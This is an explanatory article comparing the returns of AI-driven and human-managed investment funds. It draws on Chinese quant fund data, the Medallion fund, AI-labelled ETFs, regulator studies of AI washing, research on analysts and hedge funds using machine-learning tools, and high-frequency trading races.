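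The lead of quantitative funds is half as large in data from PaiPaiWang, which tracks Chinese hedge funds, and the data provider With Intelligence. In their data, long-only quantitative funds returned around 35%, just over 10 percentage points more than discretionary equity managers, according to Hedgeweek's *High-Flyer posts 57% gain as China's quant hedge funds outperform*. Both sets of figures imply that discretionary managers earned no more than about 25%, so they differ mostly in the returns they give for quantitative funds.

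The choice of funds could easily produce a difference of this size. *China private investment funds achieved 25% return in 2025* (Li, 2026) reports an average return of 25.68% across 9,934 Chinese private funds, but a median of 18.78%. A minority of funds with very large gains pulled up the average, so including or excluding a few of them can change the result substantially. "Quantitative" also includes methods other than AI, although Chinese firms have adopted machine learning quickly.

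Many of these funds are index-enhancement products, which hold shares similar to those in an index and try to beat it by a few percentage points. Most of their return in a strong year therefore comes from the market. When Chinese shares fell in 2026, they fell too. After a rout in July, 692 such products gained an average of 9.1% in one week of August, 2.9 percentage points more than their indexes, according to Hedgeweek.

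Returns were worse in October. Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026) reports that all six long-only strategies tracked by China Merchants Futures fell by more than 10%. Funds tied to the CSI 1000, an index of smaller companies, lost 16.7%. This left them down 13% for the year, which means they were up only about 4% at the end of September. Even market-neutral funds, which hedge their market exposure, lost between 3% and 5%.

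All six strategies also trailed their benchmarks in October, by as much as 4.4 points, though some were still well ahead for the year to date. Funds tied to the CSI 2000, which covers even smaller companies, had beaten that index by 18.5 points but lost money for their clients. The programs could therefore have been choosing shares well, but clients who had expected another year like 2025 were disappointed.

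The October losses don't show that human managers were better, because some well-known discretionary funds also lost more than 10%, according to Hedgeweek's *Chinese hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October AI selloff* (2026). Discretionary managers do have more freedom to avoid a fall than managers of index-enhancement products, which have to stay close to their index. Hunjin Capital held almost no shares in AI hardware by the end of September, and Intewise Capital Management reported having about 74% of its fund in cash.

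In a survey for the *2024 25年度中国量化投资白皮书* (2026), a white paper, seven in ten Chinese quantitative firms believed that excess returns on mainland Chinese shares were fading. The most common explanation, given by 42%, was that strategies had become too similar and too much money was invested in too few opportunities. The survey recorded opinions rather than returns, but the similarity firms described contrasts with the American finding of low correlation among AI funds. Chinese index-enhancement products trade in the same market and are measured against a handful of indexes, so their holdings are more likely to overlap than those of American funds that trade futures around the world.

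### The Medallion fund

The strongest single example of machines outperforming human investors is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, a firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons. According to Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market*, the fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees from 1988 to 2018. It had no losing years from 1990 to 2018. A fund with an even chance of a gain each year would have about a 1 in 540 million chance of 29 gains in a row, so luck can't explain the record, even for a fund picked out afterwards as the best of thousands.

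Medallion is also a good example of many small bets. Zuckerman quotes Robert Mercer, who later helped run the firm, as saying the fund was right 50.75% of the time. Under the law of active management, that is a skill of only 0.015. To reach an information ratio of 2, a fund with that skill would need about 17,800 independent bets a year, or around 70 every trading day, which is more than a human team could research separately.

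Outside investors can't put money into Medallion. Renaissance stopped taking new outside clients in the 1990s and later returned the remaining outside money, leaving the fund almost entirely to its employees. It has also kept the fund at about $10 billion by paying out profits. If the profits were reinvested at 39% a year, $10 billion would grow to about $270 billion in ten years. Renaissance's decision to pay them out instead suggests that the strategy would not work at that size.

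Even with its experience in computer trading, Renaissance has found it hard to repeat Medallion's success in its funds for outside clients, which hold much larger sums and trade less often. According to press reports, Medallion gained about 76% in 2020, while those funds lost between roughly a fifth and a third.

The Medallion fund shows that a systematic fund can beat both human investors and the market for decades. It is unclear how much of its profit comes from machine learning because the firm keeps its methods secret. Those methods long predate today's AI tools, and buying one of these tools doesn't give an investor access to the methods or a share of the fund.

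## Mutual funds and exchange-traded funds sold as AI-run

Anyone with a brokerage account can buy a mutual fund or an ETF whose sponsor says that AI picks the shares, unlike Medallion, which is closed to outside investors. These funds must publish their fees, holdings and returns, so researchers don't have to rely on voluntary reports as they do with hedge funds. As a group, AI funds have done about as well as funds run by people or slightly better, and studies have not found that they beat the market.

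### A lead that came partly from trading less

Rui Chen and Jinjuan Ren published an early systematic comparison in 2022. According to Alpha Architect (2024), they divided American mutual funds into 15 that used machine learning to pick shares, 300 quantitative funds that followed fixed rules, and 611 discretionary funds. Their data cover only 26 months, from November 2017 to December 2019.

The AI funds beat the discretionary funds but not the market. Their performance was statistically indistinguishable from the market's in 25 of the 26 months. Single months are a weak test, though, and even over all 26 months, a fund would need an information ratio of about 1.4 to reach a t-statistic of 2.

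Chen and Ren's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do AI-powered mutual funds outperform the market?*, gives three reasons for the lead over human managers: lower trading costs, better stock picking and fewer behavioural biases. It doesn't divide the lead among them, but the funds' turnover allows a rough estimate of the first. The AI funds replaced 31% of their portfolios a year, compared with 72% for the human-managed funds. Each replacement takes a sale and a purchase, so at the 0.30% per dollar traded used in earlier examples, the AI funds saved

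2 × (72% − 31%) × 0.30% = 0.25%

of their assets a year. At 0.70% per dollar, they saved 0.57%.

The contribution of stock selection is less certain, because the AI funds were only marginally better at it, and only in equally weighted results. Swedroe (2022), in *Man versus machine*, attributes their lead mainly to lower trading costs and to avoiding biases such as the disposition effect, the habit of selling winners too early and holding on to losers. A saver can get low turnover more cheaply from an index fund. Most human managers also trail the index on SPIVA's count, so beating them is not a demanding test.

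Praxmarer and Simon later studied American funds that disclosed using AI and reached a different result. Azar (2025) reports in *Discussion of “Assessing the Performance of AI-Labelled Portfolios” by Praxmarer and Simon* that the AI funds performed about as well as similar funds without AI and did not beat the market benchmark. They were better at timing the market but worse at picking shares, whereas Chen and Ren had found slightly better picking and no skill at timing. Both studies covered few funds, so neither skill is well established.

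### AIEQ since 2017

The AI Powered Equity ETF (AIEQ) opened in October 2017 and has the longest record of any fund of this kind. EquBot built its model, which runs on IBM's Watson platform. According to ETF Managers Trust's *Semi-Annual Report* (2023), the model ranked American companies each day by how likely they were to benefit from current economic conditions, trends and world events. It then picked the 30 to 200 companies with the most potential over the next twelve months and weighted them so that the fund would be about as volatile as the market.

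The table shows the growth of $10,000 invested at the launch. The 2024 values are calculated from annual returns of 8.22% for the fund and 14.33% for the S&P 500, as reported in Amplify ETFs' *Annual Shareholder Report* (2024).

| Date | AIEQ, after fees | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2023 | $13,259 | $17,691 |
| 30 September 2024 | about $17,300 | about $25,400 |

A fund that tracked the S&P 500 for a fee of 0.03% a year would have ended about $50 below the index. AIEQ's 0.75% fee explains only a small part of the gap of six percentage points a year.

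The fund's holdings explain more of its poor performance. On 31 March 2023, AIEQ owned Tesla but none of the other six large technology companies known as the Magnificent Seven: Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia. Its largest position was in Affirm, a consumer lender, and it had 3% in the video game retailer GameStop. Over the previous six months, the fund had gained 1.3% while the index gained 15.6%. These holdings are from a single day and the portfolio changed constantly, but Amplify, which now runs the fund, also blamed the returns of large technology shares when AIEQ trailed by nine percentage points in the year to September 2024.

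The fund's turnover that year was 1,159%, compared with an average of 31% for the AI funds in Chen and Ren's study, so low turnover is not a general feature of AI funds. The fund's purchases and sales together came to about 23 times its assets, so each 0.01% of cost per dollar traded would have reduced the year's return by about 0.23 percentage points.

That same year, AIEQ switched from active management to tracking an index. EquBot's model chooses the companies in the index and updates them monthly, so the AI still picks the shares, but the fund's benchmark now consists of those same picks and the fund can hardly fail to match it. Amplify ETFs reports one-year returns of 7.35% for the index and 6.58% for the fund, apparently to the end of October 2026. The difference is close to the fund's fee and shows only that the fund copies the model accurately.

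By the same date, the original $10,000 in AIEQ had grown to about $22,500, still less than the $25,400 an S&P 500 investor would have had two years earlier. The index would have had to lose 12% over those two years for AIEQ to catch up.

AIEQ's recent results are better than its full record. It returned 19.7% a year over the three years to October 2026 but only 3.1% a year over five, which means it lost about 32% in the first two of those five years. Around the middle of 2026, ETF Database put its five-year return at 6.6% a year, ahead of the 4.7% average for its category of ETFs. AIEQ's annual return was little more than half the 12.2% that PortfoliosLab (2026) gave for the S&P 500 over five years at about the same time, apparently without dividends.

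In *AI Funds vs. Human Expertise*, Laura Doledec, a master's student at ESSEC Business School in France, argues that the marketing of AI-labelled funds benefits from a "halo effect", because investors tend to trust data and algorithms as objective. She also argues that any lead these funds have over human managers often disappears after fees and trading costs. She writes that AIEQ has trailed the S&P 500 in every year since its launch. The fund's 2023 and 2024 shareholder reports show it behind over one year, five years and its whole life, but these periods overlap, so they can't confirm the claim for each calendar year. According to Doledec, AIEQ has also been more volatile than the index and has had a lower Sharpe ratio, which means it has also trailed after adjusting for risk.

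### Two ETFs launched in 2026

FINQ, another AI investment firm, launched two ETFs in February 2026 that give a model more complete control. According to FINQ's *Supplement to the Summary Prospectuses* (2026), the model for the first ETF, AIUP, ranks all 500 companies in the S&P 500 every day using news, company filings, analysts' reports and social media. The fund typically holds the top 14 to 20. FINQ's staff watch for malfunctions but may override the model's choices only to comply with regulations.

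The second fund, AINT, is dollar-neutral, which means it buys some shares and sells short an equal value of others. The table uses exchange prices from Stock Analysis' *FINQ FIRST U.S. Large Cap AI-Managed Equity ETF (AIUP)* (2026) and *FINQ DOLLAR NEUTRAL U.S. Large Cap AI-Managed Equity ETF (AINT)* (2026), and the site's August pages for both funds.

| | AIUP | AINT |
|---|---|---|
| Annual fee | 0.70% | 1.25% |
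| Price on 28 August 2026 | $29.99 | $30.47 |
| Price on 27 November 2026 | $21.76 | $23.79 |
| Change over the three months | −27% | −22% |
| Fall from highest to lowest price | −39% | −39% |
| Assets on 27 November | $3.7 million | $8.8 million |

Trackinsight's *FINQ FIRST U.S. Large Cap AI-Managed Equity ETF* (2026) shows that AIUP fell 3.14% between 6 February and 4 November, then fell 9.77% in one day. These figures imply a starting price of about $24.50, so AIUP was up about 22% by late August and down about 11% by late November.

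AINT's losses are more surprising, because a general fall in the market should hurt the shares it owns and help its short positions. Suppose a fund owns a dollar of shares and shorts another dollar's worth for every dollar of capital. If the shares it owns fall by 30% and the ones it has shorted fall by 8%, it loses 22%. This can happen because the model's picks were poor, or because the fund bought volatile shares and shorted calmer ones. In the second case, the fund has a positive beta even though its long and short positions are equal in dollars, so part of its gain before the autumn may also have come from the market.

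Neither fund has existed long enough to test for skill. If a portfolio of 17 shares has an unexplained volatility of 25% a year, luck alone will typically move its return by more than 20 percentage points over ten months. The funds are also so small that they may not last. AIUP's fee brings in about $26,000 a year at the fund's November size.

### What European regulators found

For *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025), analysts at the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, searched 825,000 documents from 44,000 funds for mentions of AI or machine learning. They then read the results to separate funds that use AI from those that only invest in AI companies, and found 145 that said they used it. The number of these funds on the market rose from 57 in early 2020 to 115 in mid-2023, then fell to 106 by early 2024, when they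 managed about €13 billion.

Between mid-2021 and mid-2024, the equity funds that used AI returned an average of 1.11% a quarter after costs, compared with 0.70% for other equity funds, but the difference was not statistically significant. When ESMA measured each fund against its own benchmark, the two groups performed almost the same, with an alpha of −0.37% a quarter for the AI funds and −0.35% for the others.

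Over a year, these shortfalls come to about 1.5% and 1.4%. Average annual fees were 1.37% for the AI funds and 1.52% for the others, so both groups roughly matched their benchmarks before fees.

ESMA's estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage for the AI funds. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in alpha runs from −0.23% to 0.19% a quarter, so the AI funds could have done better by almost 0.8% a year or worse by 0.9%. ESMA also compared funds of similar size, age and investment focus, and again found no significant difference.

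### AI washing and unreliable labels

A fund may also exaggerate its use of AI or claim it falsely, a practice known as AI washing. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers over such claims. One of them, the Toronto firm Delphia, said from 2019 to 2023 that it used its clients' data to make its AI smarter, so that it could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big" (SEC, 2024). The SEC found that Delphia did not have the AI and machine-learning capabilities it claimed.

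The other firm, Global Predictions of San Francisco, had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised expert forecasts driven by AI. The SEC found both claims false or misleading. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Fines Two Firms for Bogus Artificial Intelligence Claims* (2024) reports that Global Predictions later said it had clarified its marketing.

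ESMA considers AI washing in European funds "contained", but investors can still learn little from a truthful label. AI was the main driver of investment decisions in about 30% of the 145 funds, and these held 5% of the group's assets. Even among funds with AI in their names, only about half relied mainly on AI for those decisions.

The opposite error, counting funds that use AI as human-run, is probably more common. ESMA cites a survey in which 54% of asset managers said they used AI in their investment strategies or research, yet only 0.3% of the funds ESMA searched disclosed any use. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) confirms that some firms now use AI in portfolio management itself. The "human" group in these studies therefore includes funds whose managers trade with machine-learning signals, such as those examined in *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and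 Mutual Fund Performance* (Hu, Rohrer and Zhang, 2025).

If labels are unrelated to skill, both kinds of error shrink the difference that a study can measure:

measured gap = true gap × (share of labelled funds that really use AI − share of unlabelled funds that use it)

Suppose AI adds two percentage points a year, but 40% of the labelled funds don't use it and 10% of the unlabelled ones do. The measured gap between the two groups would be 2 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 1 point. If AI helps only when it drives the decisions, which it does in 30% of labelled funds and no others, the gap drops to 0.6 points. ESMA's main comparison could easily have missed a gap that small. Its analysts tested the funds driven mainly by AI separately and found no significant difference, but only about 13 of these were equity funds.

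The same dilution would hide any harm that AI does. Labels can also bias the result if certain funds are more likely to adopt them. The AI group will look worse than it should if struggling funds add "AI" to their names to attract clients, and better if firms drop the label after a bad year.

The number of AI funds also depends on the counting method. As a first step, Wong (2025) screened the prospectuses of 87,090 equity funds and found at least one AI-related keyword in 16,529 of them, or 19%. But a keyword alone doesn't show that a fund uses AI to invest. ESMA's analysts read the passages their search had found and were left with 0.3% of their funds. Zhu (2026) lists ways to avoid relying on labels, such as counting AI specialists among a firm's staff or checking how closely a fund's holdings match the picks of a machine-learning model. These methods are harder to manipulate, but a portfolio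 can match a model's picks even if nobody used the model.

### What a 0.75% fee requires

A fund that charges 0.75% a year has to earn more than a 0.03% index fund just to give its clients the same return. If both funds take the same market risk, the gross alpha it needs is

0.75% − 0.03% = 0.72% a year

after trading costs but before the fee. The figure is slightly higher in a good year, because the fee also applies to the gains. If the market returns 10% and each fund takes its fee at the end of the year, the expensive fund needs a gross return of about 10.8%.

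The table shows what happens to $10,000 over twenty years if the market returns 8% a year and none of the funds has any gross alpha.

| Fund | Annual fee | Gross alpha needed | Value after 20 years with no alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund | 0.03% | none | $46,300 |
| AIUP | 0.70% | 0.67% | $40,500 |
| AIEQ | 0.75% | 0.72% | $40,100 |
| Average European equity fund using AI | 1.37% | 1.34% | $35,400 |

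Trading costs raise the return a fund needs to match the market. At AIEQ's 2024 turnover and a cost of 0.05% per dollar traded, the model's picks would have to beat the market by almost 1.9 percentage points a year before any costs. Investors who buy and later sell the ETF's shares also pay the gap between the buying and selling prices, which Amplify reports is typically 0.31% for AIEQ.

An alpha of 0.72% is small enough to be plausible for a good model, but it is also very hard to detect. With an unexplained volatility of 4% a year, a fund would need a record of

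(2 × 4 ÷ 0.72)² ≈ 123 years

for its expected t-statistic to reach 2. AIEQ has been running for nine.

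## Human managers who add AI tools

Some hedge funds let AI run the fund, but far more fund managers use it to help them choose shares. A manager with a good tool could in principle do better than either a person or a machine working alone, if each catches mistakes that the other makes. Testing this requires comparing the person alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same task, but most studies measure only two of the three.

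### Analysts, a program and the two combined

The study that comes closest to having all three, *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2021), looks at analysts at banks and brokers. Cao, Jiang and colleagues built a program that predicts a company's share price at the end of the year. Whenever an analyst published a price target, the program made its own forecast from the accounts, filings and economic data available just before. It learned from the previous five years of such cases and never saw the analysts' forecasts.

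From 2001 to 2016, the program's forecast was closer to the actual price than the analyst's 53.7% of the time. A linear regression's forecast was closer only 19.3% of the time. When Cao and colleagues added the analysts' forecasts to the program's inputs, the combination beat 57.3% of analysts' forecasts and did better than the program alone in every year. With data to 2018, the program alone beat 54.5% of analysts' forecasts and the combination beat 57.8%, according to IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), and the combination beat the program in most years.

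Beating 57% of forecasts is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who copies the middle forecast always beats at least half of the others without doing any research. If nine analysts follow a company, the four highest forecasts are further off than the middle one when the price ends up below it, and the four lowest are further off when the price ends up above it.

Combining forecasts also helps because their errors partly cancel out. By the earlier formula for independent bets, two equally accurate forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 count as about 1.1 independent forecasts, and averaging them reduces the error by about 5%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from averaging rather than from anything the analysts knew.

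Still, the cases analysts won suggest that they had useful knowledge. They did better on small and thinly traded companies, on companies with a lot of intangible assets, such as patents and brands, and in industries that were in trouble. A program that learns from only five years of data may have no industry slump to learn from. The program did better when there was a lot of public information. In the 2021 abstract, the program has the advantage with complex companies, but in Cao and colleagues' January 2022 draft, people have it when the complexity comes with intangible assets. One of the *Mimicking Finance* researchers similarly told Advisor Perspectives (2026) that the trades a model can't predict are "where genuine alpha lives".

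Combining the analysts with the program was most useful for avoiding very bad forecasts, a benefit that Cao and colleagues also stress in the version of their paper published in 2024. According to Alpha Architect, the combination avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the program's, though it beat the program alone only 54.8% of the time.

But no analyst in this test saw the program's forecast. The "pair" is a program that takes human forecasts as input, so the result doesn't show how well a person would use a program's advice. Cao and colleagues have some evidence on that from when new kinds of data became available, such as satellite counts of the cars outside shops. Analysts who covered the affected companies improved relative to the program, mainly those whose employers had been hiring AI specialists. But the program didn't get the new data, so the data alone could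 explain part of the gain.

Ye studies earnings forecasts from 47 stock markets between 1985 and 2024 and finds that machines have narrowed the gap with human analysts at short horizons but have not overtaken them.

### Hedge funds and ChatGPT

Investors are harder to study than analysts because funds rarely disclose which tools their managers use. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore inferred the use of ChatGPT from funds' trades. They gave ChatGPT transcripts of companies' earnings calls and asked it 14 questions about each, such as whether the company expected its revenue to change over the next quarter. They converted each answer into a score between −1 and 1.

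They then tried to explain how each of 644 hedge fund companies had changed its holdings in each quarter from 2016 to September 2024. One regression used five ordinary variables, including company size and past returns, and a second added ChatGPT's 14 scores. The difference is their measure:

reliance = R² with ChatGPT's scores − R² without them

If the ordinary variables explain 10% of the variation in a company's trades and adding the scores raises this to 36%, the company's reliance is 0.26, the sample average.

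Adding any 14 variables raises R², even if they are random numbers. The expected increase is about 14 ÷ (n − 1), where n is the number of holdings in the regression. A company with 55 holdings would have a measured reliance of about 0.26 even if it never used ChatGPT, so the measure partly reflects how few holdings a company has.

To count users, Sheng and colleagues applied a statistical test that does allow for the number of variables. About 3% of companies passed it before 2022. After subtracting false positives, they estimate that 21% were using such tools by the end of 2022, over 40% in 2023 and close to 60% in 2024. A 2025 survey of 33 of the companies implied 21%, 33% and 63% for those years, which supports the count well. However, most of their results on returns use the raw reliance measure.

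After the technology became available, quarterly alpha at companies at the 75th percentile of reliance on it rose by 0.45 to 0.87 percentage points relative to companies at the 25th percentile, depending on the factor model. That is 1.8% to 3.5% a year, which the abstract rounds to 2–4%. These returns are for the shares each company reported holding at the end of the previous quarter. They exclude short positions, trades within the quarter, trading costs and fees, so clients may have received much less of the gain, or none.

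Large, old and active hedge fund companies gained, while small, young and less active ones did not. Asset managers that run no hedge funds also adopted the tools but had no clear benefit. The largest difference was in staff. Although anyone can rent the tools, they seem to have helped mainly companies that already employed people to use them. Among companies that had advertised AI jobs before ChatGPT's release, an increase of one standard deviation in reliance on the tools came with an extra 1.32 percentage points of return a quarter, compared with 0.25 points among the rest.

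Sheng and colleagues also split each company's trades by whether they matched the direction of ChatGPT's scores. The measured return was 2.57% a quarter for trades that matched and 0.35% for the others. The calculation multiplies each share's return by the percentage change in the holding, so these are not ordinary returns. Large purchases produce high figures in a rising market, whatever prompted them.

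### Mutual funds that hold what a model would buy

Hu and colleagues looked for older kinds of machine learning in the holdings of 5,024 American mutual funds, over roughly two decades to 2022. They trained a neural network on company data and on text from filings, earnings calls and 697 million news articles. Each quarter it ranked all shares by expected return, and Hu and colleagues scored them from −5 for the bottom tenth to +5 for the top tenth. A fund's own score is

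sum over all shares of (weight in the fund − weight in its benchmark) × share's score

If a fund has 3% of its money in a share that makes up 1% of its benchmark, and the network scores the share +5, the holding adds (0.03 − 0.01) × 5 = 0.10 to the fund's score. Holding none of a share that makes up 2% of the benchmark and scores −4 adds another 0.08. The top tenth of funds averaged 0.87 and the bottom tenth −1.35.

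In the following quarter, the top tenth beat the bottom tenth by 2.4% to 3.0% a year after adjustment for risk. More than half of this gap came from the poor results of the bottom tenth, whose managers were betting against the network. The top tenth had an alpha of 1.1% to 1.4% a year before fees. The average fund charged about 1%, so at that fee clients would have kept 0.1% to 0.4%.

The neural-network portfolios in the founding backtest traded directly on the network's ranking, turning over about 120% of one side of the portfolio each month, which costs 4.3% a year at 0.30% per dollar traded. The top funds replaced only 57.5% of their holdings a year, which costs about 0.35% at the same rate. Of the funds in the top fifth, 62% were still there a quarter later and 46% a year later. The top funds also tended to be small, so their orders moved prices less, and they favored companies with a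 lot of public information. Hu says in SMU Cox's *Are AI and Big Data Creating Competitive Advantages* that it "requires manager skills to decide what to trade based on machine output".

The low turnover is partly due to the sample, because the researchers excluded funds with turnover above 200%. That rule would have excluded a fund that traded every time its model's output changed, as AIEQ did in 2024.

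A patient fund with a high score may not be using machine learning. A manager who buys cheap, small companies on judgement will often own shares the network rates highly, and value and small-company funds did score higher. Against this, Hu and colleagues report that 46 funds that describe themselves as AI funds scored 0.68 higher than others of the same style, which is about one standard deviation. Their other check offers weaker support. Funds whose parent companies employ more AI specialists have higher scores, but an increase of one standard deviation in such staff raises the score by only about 0.04. When the researchers used both measures to predict returns, only the holdings score worked. They take this to mean that many AI staff work on things other than investing, but the result would be the same if returns depended on owning the right shares, however the manager found them.

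### Managers whose rivals got new data

New tools can also hurt the managers who don't have them. Bonelli and Foucault (2024), in *Displaced by Big Data?*, studied what happened when RS Metrics began selling satellite counts of the cars parked at American retailers' stores. The company started covering 48 retailers at different dates between 2009 and 2017. The dataset has millions of entries, so a manager needs programming skills or specialist staff to use it.

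For each share in each fund, Bonelli and Foucault calculated

stock-picking = (weight in the fund − weight in the market) × (share's return − beta × market's return)

If a fund has 3% of its money in a stock that makes up 1% of the market, and the stock beats its expected return by 10%, the fund gains 0.2 percentage points relative to the market. Before satellite data became available, funds had been picking well among the retailers it covered. Afterwards, their one-year gain per stock, measured this way, fell by 0.106 percentage points, or nearly a third of a standard deviation, enough to erase their earlier advantage.

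Funds located near a retailer's headquarters or main stores suffered a drop about four times as large. Local knowledge had helped when few investors could tell how busy the shops were. The managers who had been best at picking these shares also lost the most. The number of funds holding a covered retailer fell by about 20%, and some of the money went into similar companies that the satellites didn't cover.

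Bonelli and Foucault could not see which funds bought the data, so they measured the average loss but not the buyers' gains. Analysts improved at brokers that hired AI staff, and together the two results suggest that the same kind of data helped those equipped to use it and made older expertise less valuable.

### Correcting a chatbot's work

In the remaining study, people check a language model's answers before trading on them. For *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's market regulator, the CNMV, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 shares in Spain's main index. They did this every month from April 2025 to January 2026, before anyone knew the outcome. Each portfolio bought the five highest-rated shares and sold short the five lowest.

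They asked the model in three ways. The simple question let the model choose its method. The structured question gave it a formula with fixed weights for measures such as the price-earnings ratio, revenue growth, recent price movements and news. In the third version, a person reviewed the structured answers and had the model correct its mistakes.

| Average of the four models | Simple question | Structured question | Structured and checked |
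|---|---|---|---|
| Return above the index, per month | 0.35% | 2.24% | 3.04% |
| t-statistic | 0.18 | 2.16 | 2.45 |
| Shares correctly classed as beating or trailing the index | 55.4% | 57.9% | 57.1% |

The models' work needed many corrections. One model used the accounts of a different company, Amadeus Fire, for the Spanish travel technology firm Amadeus. Another calculated a weighted score as 0.71 instead of 0.56, and some treated a low price-earnings ratio as a bad sign. Models sometimes kept using a figure they had already labelled as wrong. These errors became rarer over the ten months but had not disappeared by January 2026.

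Most of the improvement came from the formula. Human checking added an average of 0.80 percentage points a month. ChatGPT's monthly return doubled from 1.5% to 3.0% and Perplexity's rose from 2.3% to 3.5%, while Gemini and DeepSeek gained only about 0.2 and 0.3 points. Monthly results vary by several points, so a ten-month average has an error of more than one point, and the benefit of checking could be chance. Checking also didn't raise the share of correct classifications. Reviewers could continue checking past the first trading day of the month, when the portfolio's returns had already begun. They were supposed to use only earlier information, but the several days of prices they might have seen by then could have influenced their decisions.

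The study also has no result for people working alone. The researchers supplied the formula, and a spreadsheet with accurate data could calculate most of it. The checked portfolios may have done well because the formula happened to suit Spanish shares in those months, in which case the language model contributed little and made errors that someone had to fix.

### Whether better managers adopt AI first

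The main objection to crediting AI with these gains is that rich or skilled managers may adopt it first and would have done well anyway. Randomly giving a tool to some working managers but not others would show whether AI caused the gains, but none of these research teams did this.

The objection is most serious for the hedge fund study, because Sheng and colleagues found in a May 2025 draft that large, active and previously successful companies were the first to adopt ChatGPT. The researchers reply that if these companies were simply better, they should have been ahead before OpenAI released the model behind ChatGPT in 2022. Before that release, companies with high reliance earned no more than others, after allowing for size, age, turnover, risk and past returns.

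This accounts for a permanent advantage but not for one that appeared at the same time. The companies that gained most already employed AI specialists, who may have seen earlier than others that chipmakers and other AI suppliers would profit from the boom ChatGPT set off. The factor models would count gains on those shares as alpha, as with GPT-4o's list of famous companies.

Sheng and colleagues also used ChatGPT's outages to test whether the tool produces the returns. If it does, its users should lose some of their lead in quarters when it often fails. Their lead did shrink in raw returns and after adjustment for the market, but the effect was not significant in the three- and four-factor models. The test compared only nine quarters, and an outage of a few hours hardly matters to a fund that holds shares for months. In the survey, about 80% of companies noticed no real effect. The researchers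 call this evidence weak.

Money probably doesn't explain the mutual fund result, because the funds with high scores were smaller and belonged to smaller fund companies. Skill may explain part of it, since these funds already had better returns and lower fees. After the researchers account for such differences, the gap between the top and bottom tenths shrinks to about 1.4% a year.

Cao and colleagues avoid the problem in their main test by adding every analyst's forecast to the program themselves, so no analyst chose to take part. Their test with new data is more vulnerable to it. Analysts didn't decide when the satellite counts became available, but a broker that hires AI specialists may also pay for better analysts. In the Spanish study, all three methods used the same models, shares and months, so differences in resources between managers can't explain the results.

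Bonelli and Foucault have the most convincing answer. They compare shares in retailers that the satellites covered with other shares the same fund held in the same quarter. The fund's budget, staff and general skill are the same for both groups, so they can't explain why its picks got worse only among the covered shares. RS Metrics chose which retailers to cover and might have picked ones that were becoming harder to predict. But the decline began only after coverage started, and it also appeared when the researchers compared each retailer with companies of similar size in the same industry.

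## Speed and the profits of high-frequency trading

A human manager can buy satellite data or hire someone who understands it, but no person can react to prices as fast as a high-frequency trading firm's computers, which can read a price and send an order within a few millionths of a second. These firms trade their own money, hold most positions only briefly, and make some of their profit because their orders arrive first.

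### How an out-of-date price becomes a profit

Suppose a share trades on two exchanges, A and B, and on both of them a seller can get £10.00 for it and a buyer can have it for £10.01. A large buyer takes all the cheap shares on A, and the prices there move up to £10.02 and £10.03. On B, a market maker (a firm that earns its living by standing ready to buy and sell) is still offering 2,000 shares at £10.01. The first firm to reach that offer can buy the shares and resell them on A:

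2,000 × (£10.02 − £10.01) = £20

before fees. The market maker has sold too cheaply and bears the loss. Traders call this latency arbitrage, or sniping. Latency is the delay between a signal and the response to it.

Every firm in the race sees the same public price, so the winner does not need a better forecast than the losers. The market maker is also racing, to cancel its offer before the other firms can trade on it. Because an exchange handles messages one at a time, the market maker has to beat every rival. If it races against five equally fast rivals, it will be too late five times out of six on average. It recovers these losses by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices, which all its customers pay.

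*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes spending on speed as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two equally fast firms share £10 million a year from races to trade first. If one spends £3 million on a faster connection, it wins every race and keeps £7 million, while its rival gets nothing. So both spend the money, remain equally fast, and keep £2 million each instead of £5 million.

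### Counting the races

Ordinary market data show the winner of a race between traders but not the losers, because an order that arrives too late changes nothing on the exchange. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021) identified the losers from the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, which Britain's financial regulator obtained for them. The records cover 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and include the exchange's replies to failed attempts.

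They counted a race when at least two traders tried to take the same offer, or one tried to take it while another tried to cancel it, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. They set this limit by adding the time the exchange took to answer the first message, typically 150 microseconds (millionths of a second), to the fastest reaction they had seen from any trader, 29 microseconds. They capped the total at 500 microseconds.

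The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Messages arriving at random would have produced fewer than four apparent races a day, so coincidence explains almost none of them. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median margin was 46 microseconds. A person needs around 200,000 microseconds to react to something on a screen. Each share's races took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for 22% of its trading volume.

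The average race was worth only about £2. About 20% of races had lost money a second later, because the price moved back or other news arrived. Excluding races that broke even, roughly 70% made a profit, far better than the 50.75% success rate quoted for the Medallion fund.

Six firms accounted for more than 80% of both the wins and the losses. They did about 80% of the trading against stale quotes but had posted only 42% of those quotes. Much of the money therefore went from slower market makers to the fastest firms.

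Aquilina and colleagues express the cost as a tax on trading. Race profits came to 0.42 basis points of all the money traded, or 0.53 basis points of the money traded outside races. Investors outside the races paid about 3.2 basis points per trade in the form of the spread (measured from the midpoint between the buying and selling prices), so ending the races would reduce that cost by

0.53 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 17%

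An exchange could collect orders over a brief interval and match them all at one price, so that arriving a few microseconds earlier would bring no benefit.

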